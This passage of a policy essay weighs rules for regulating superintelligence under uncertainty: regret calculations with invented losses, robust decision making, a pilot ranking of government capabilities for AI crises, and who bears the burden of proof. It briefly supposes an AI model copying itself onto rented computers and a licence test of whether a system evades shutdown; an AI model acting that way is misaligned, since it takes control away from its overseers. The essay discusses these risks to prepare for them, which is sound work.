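Even the regret rule, which leaves out probabilities, is not neutral and can be more cautious than the experts who are worried. With the original losses, no restriction gives the lowest average loss if the chance of the dangerous world is below about 4 percent, triggers do if it is between 4 and 26 percent, and prohibition does if it is higher. The median concerned participant in the 2023 collaboration put the chance at 20 percent and would therefore choose triggers, while the regret rule leads to prohibition.

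The answer also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose prohibition costs 25 and somebody adds the option of closing every large AI data centre, which loses 60 in the safe world and nothing in the dangerous one. The largest regret for triggers rises from 5 to 30, because closing the data centres would have avoided the whole loss of 30. The largest regret for prohibition stays at 25, so prohibition now wins. An assessor could therefore get the answer they wanted by adding an option that is not itself chosen.

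Adding a possible world can have the same effect. Starting from the original losses, an analyst could add a world in which AI is dangerous and a foreign rival ignores the American ban. If the loss there is 100 with no restriction, 60 with triggers and 110 with prohibition, the largest regret for prohibition rises from 10 to 50, while that for triggers stays at 20. Supporters of a ban would probably dispute the 110, and they should be able to see that the result depends on it. Dominitz and Manski stress that no single rule is best and that the choice can change a lot depending on which possible worlds are included. They also warn against making that set so small that it assumes knowledge nobody has, or so large that it ignores good evidence.

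### Robust decision making

Real policies have many versions, and the future could differ in more than two ways. Robust decision making applies similar reasoning on a much larger scale. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the policy and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

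Climate researchers have the models to do something like this. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used competing models of the climate and the economy. The researchers averaged over the uncertain numbers within each model, but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves. They then looked for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across the models, and that policy cut emissions faster. For superintelligence, nobody has an accepted model for calculating the losses, so a computer would be comparing thousands of guesses.

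Mengesha and colleagues still used part of the method by asking what a government would need to be able to do in a range of AI crises, which is easier to answer than how likely each crisis is. For example, officials can already work out which agency would respond if a model copied itself onto rented computers, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown. Britain's experience before Covid-19 shows why a range is important. A flu pandemic had been at the top of the national risk register since 2008, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads widely among people without symptoms.

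The choice of scenarios can bias the results. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues picked scenarios to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, for each of four risks: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They then rated how much each government capability would help in each scenario, and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules.

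Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 percent. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could begin preparing before it settles how cautious to be. But this was a small pilot in which the researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated none of them more than twice.

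### Who has to prove their case?

While the evidence is incomplete, a legislature needs a default, and people disagree about who should have to justify departing from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want restrictions should have to justify them. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits would burden some people much more than others. They therefore look only for reasons why estimates of the risk might be too high, since nobody is using low estimates to justify restrictions.

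Supporters of a ban reply that building superintelligence also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bengio made their main point in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. American law already puts the burden of proof on the makers of some products, such as drug companies, which must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. With leaded petrol, the burden fell on those who wanted a ban.

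A legislature can specify what evidence would be enough and who has to produce it, so that neither side can demand proof the other cannot provide. Demanding a guarantee of safety amounts to a permanent ban, because no scientist can guarantee that a new technology is safe. Nobody can show a past case of superintelligence causing a catastrophe either, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a precaution. To get a licence, for example, a developer might have to show that independent testers tried to make its system evade shutdown and failed.

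The five options differ in who bears the burden of proof. With no new restriction, or with monitoring alone, anyone who wants to stop a project has to make the case for stopping it. Under licensing or prohibition, the developer has to make the case for going ahead. Triggers leave the burden on critics until a test produces a specified result, then move it to the developer. An assessor can note who bears the burden beside each option without taking a side, and a legislator with a firm view on this may be able to rule out several options at once.

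Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that governments adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. In the invented example, triggers cost 3 in the safe world, so they fail the first test unless the testing brings other benefits worth more than that. Imposing no new restriction fails the reader's test. Mandatory incident reports might pass both, because they would help companies defend themselves against ordinary cyberattacks even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.
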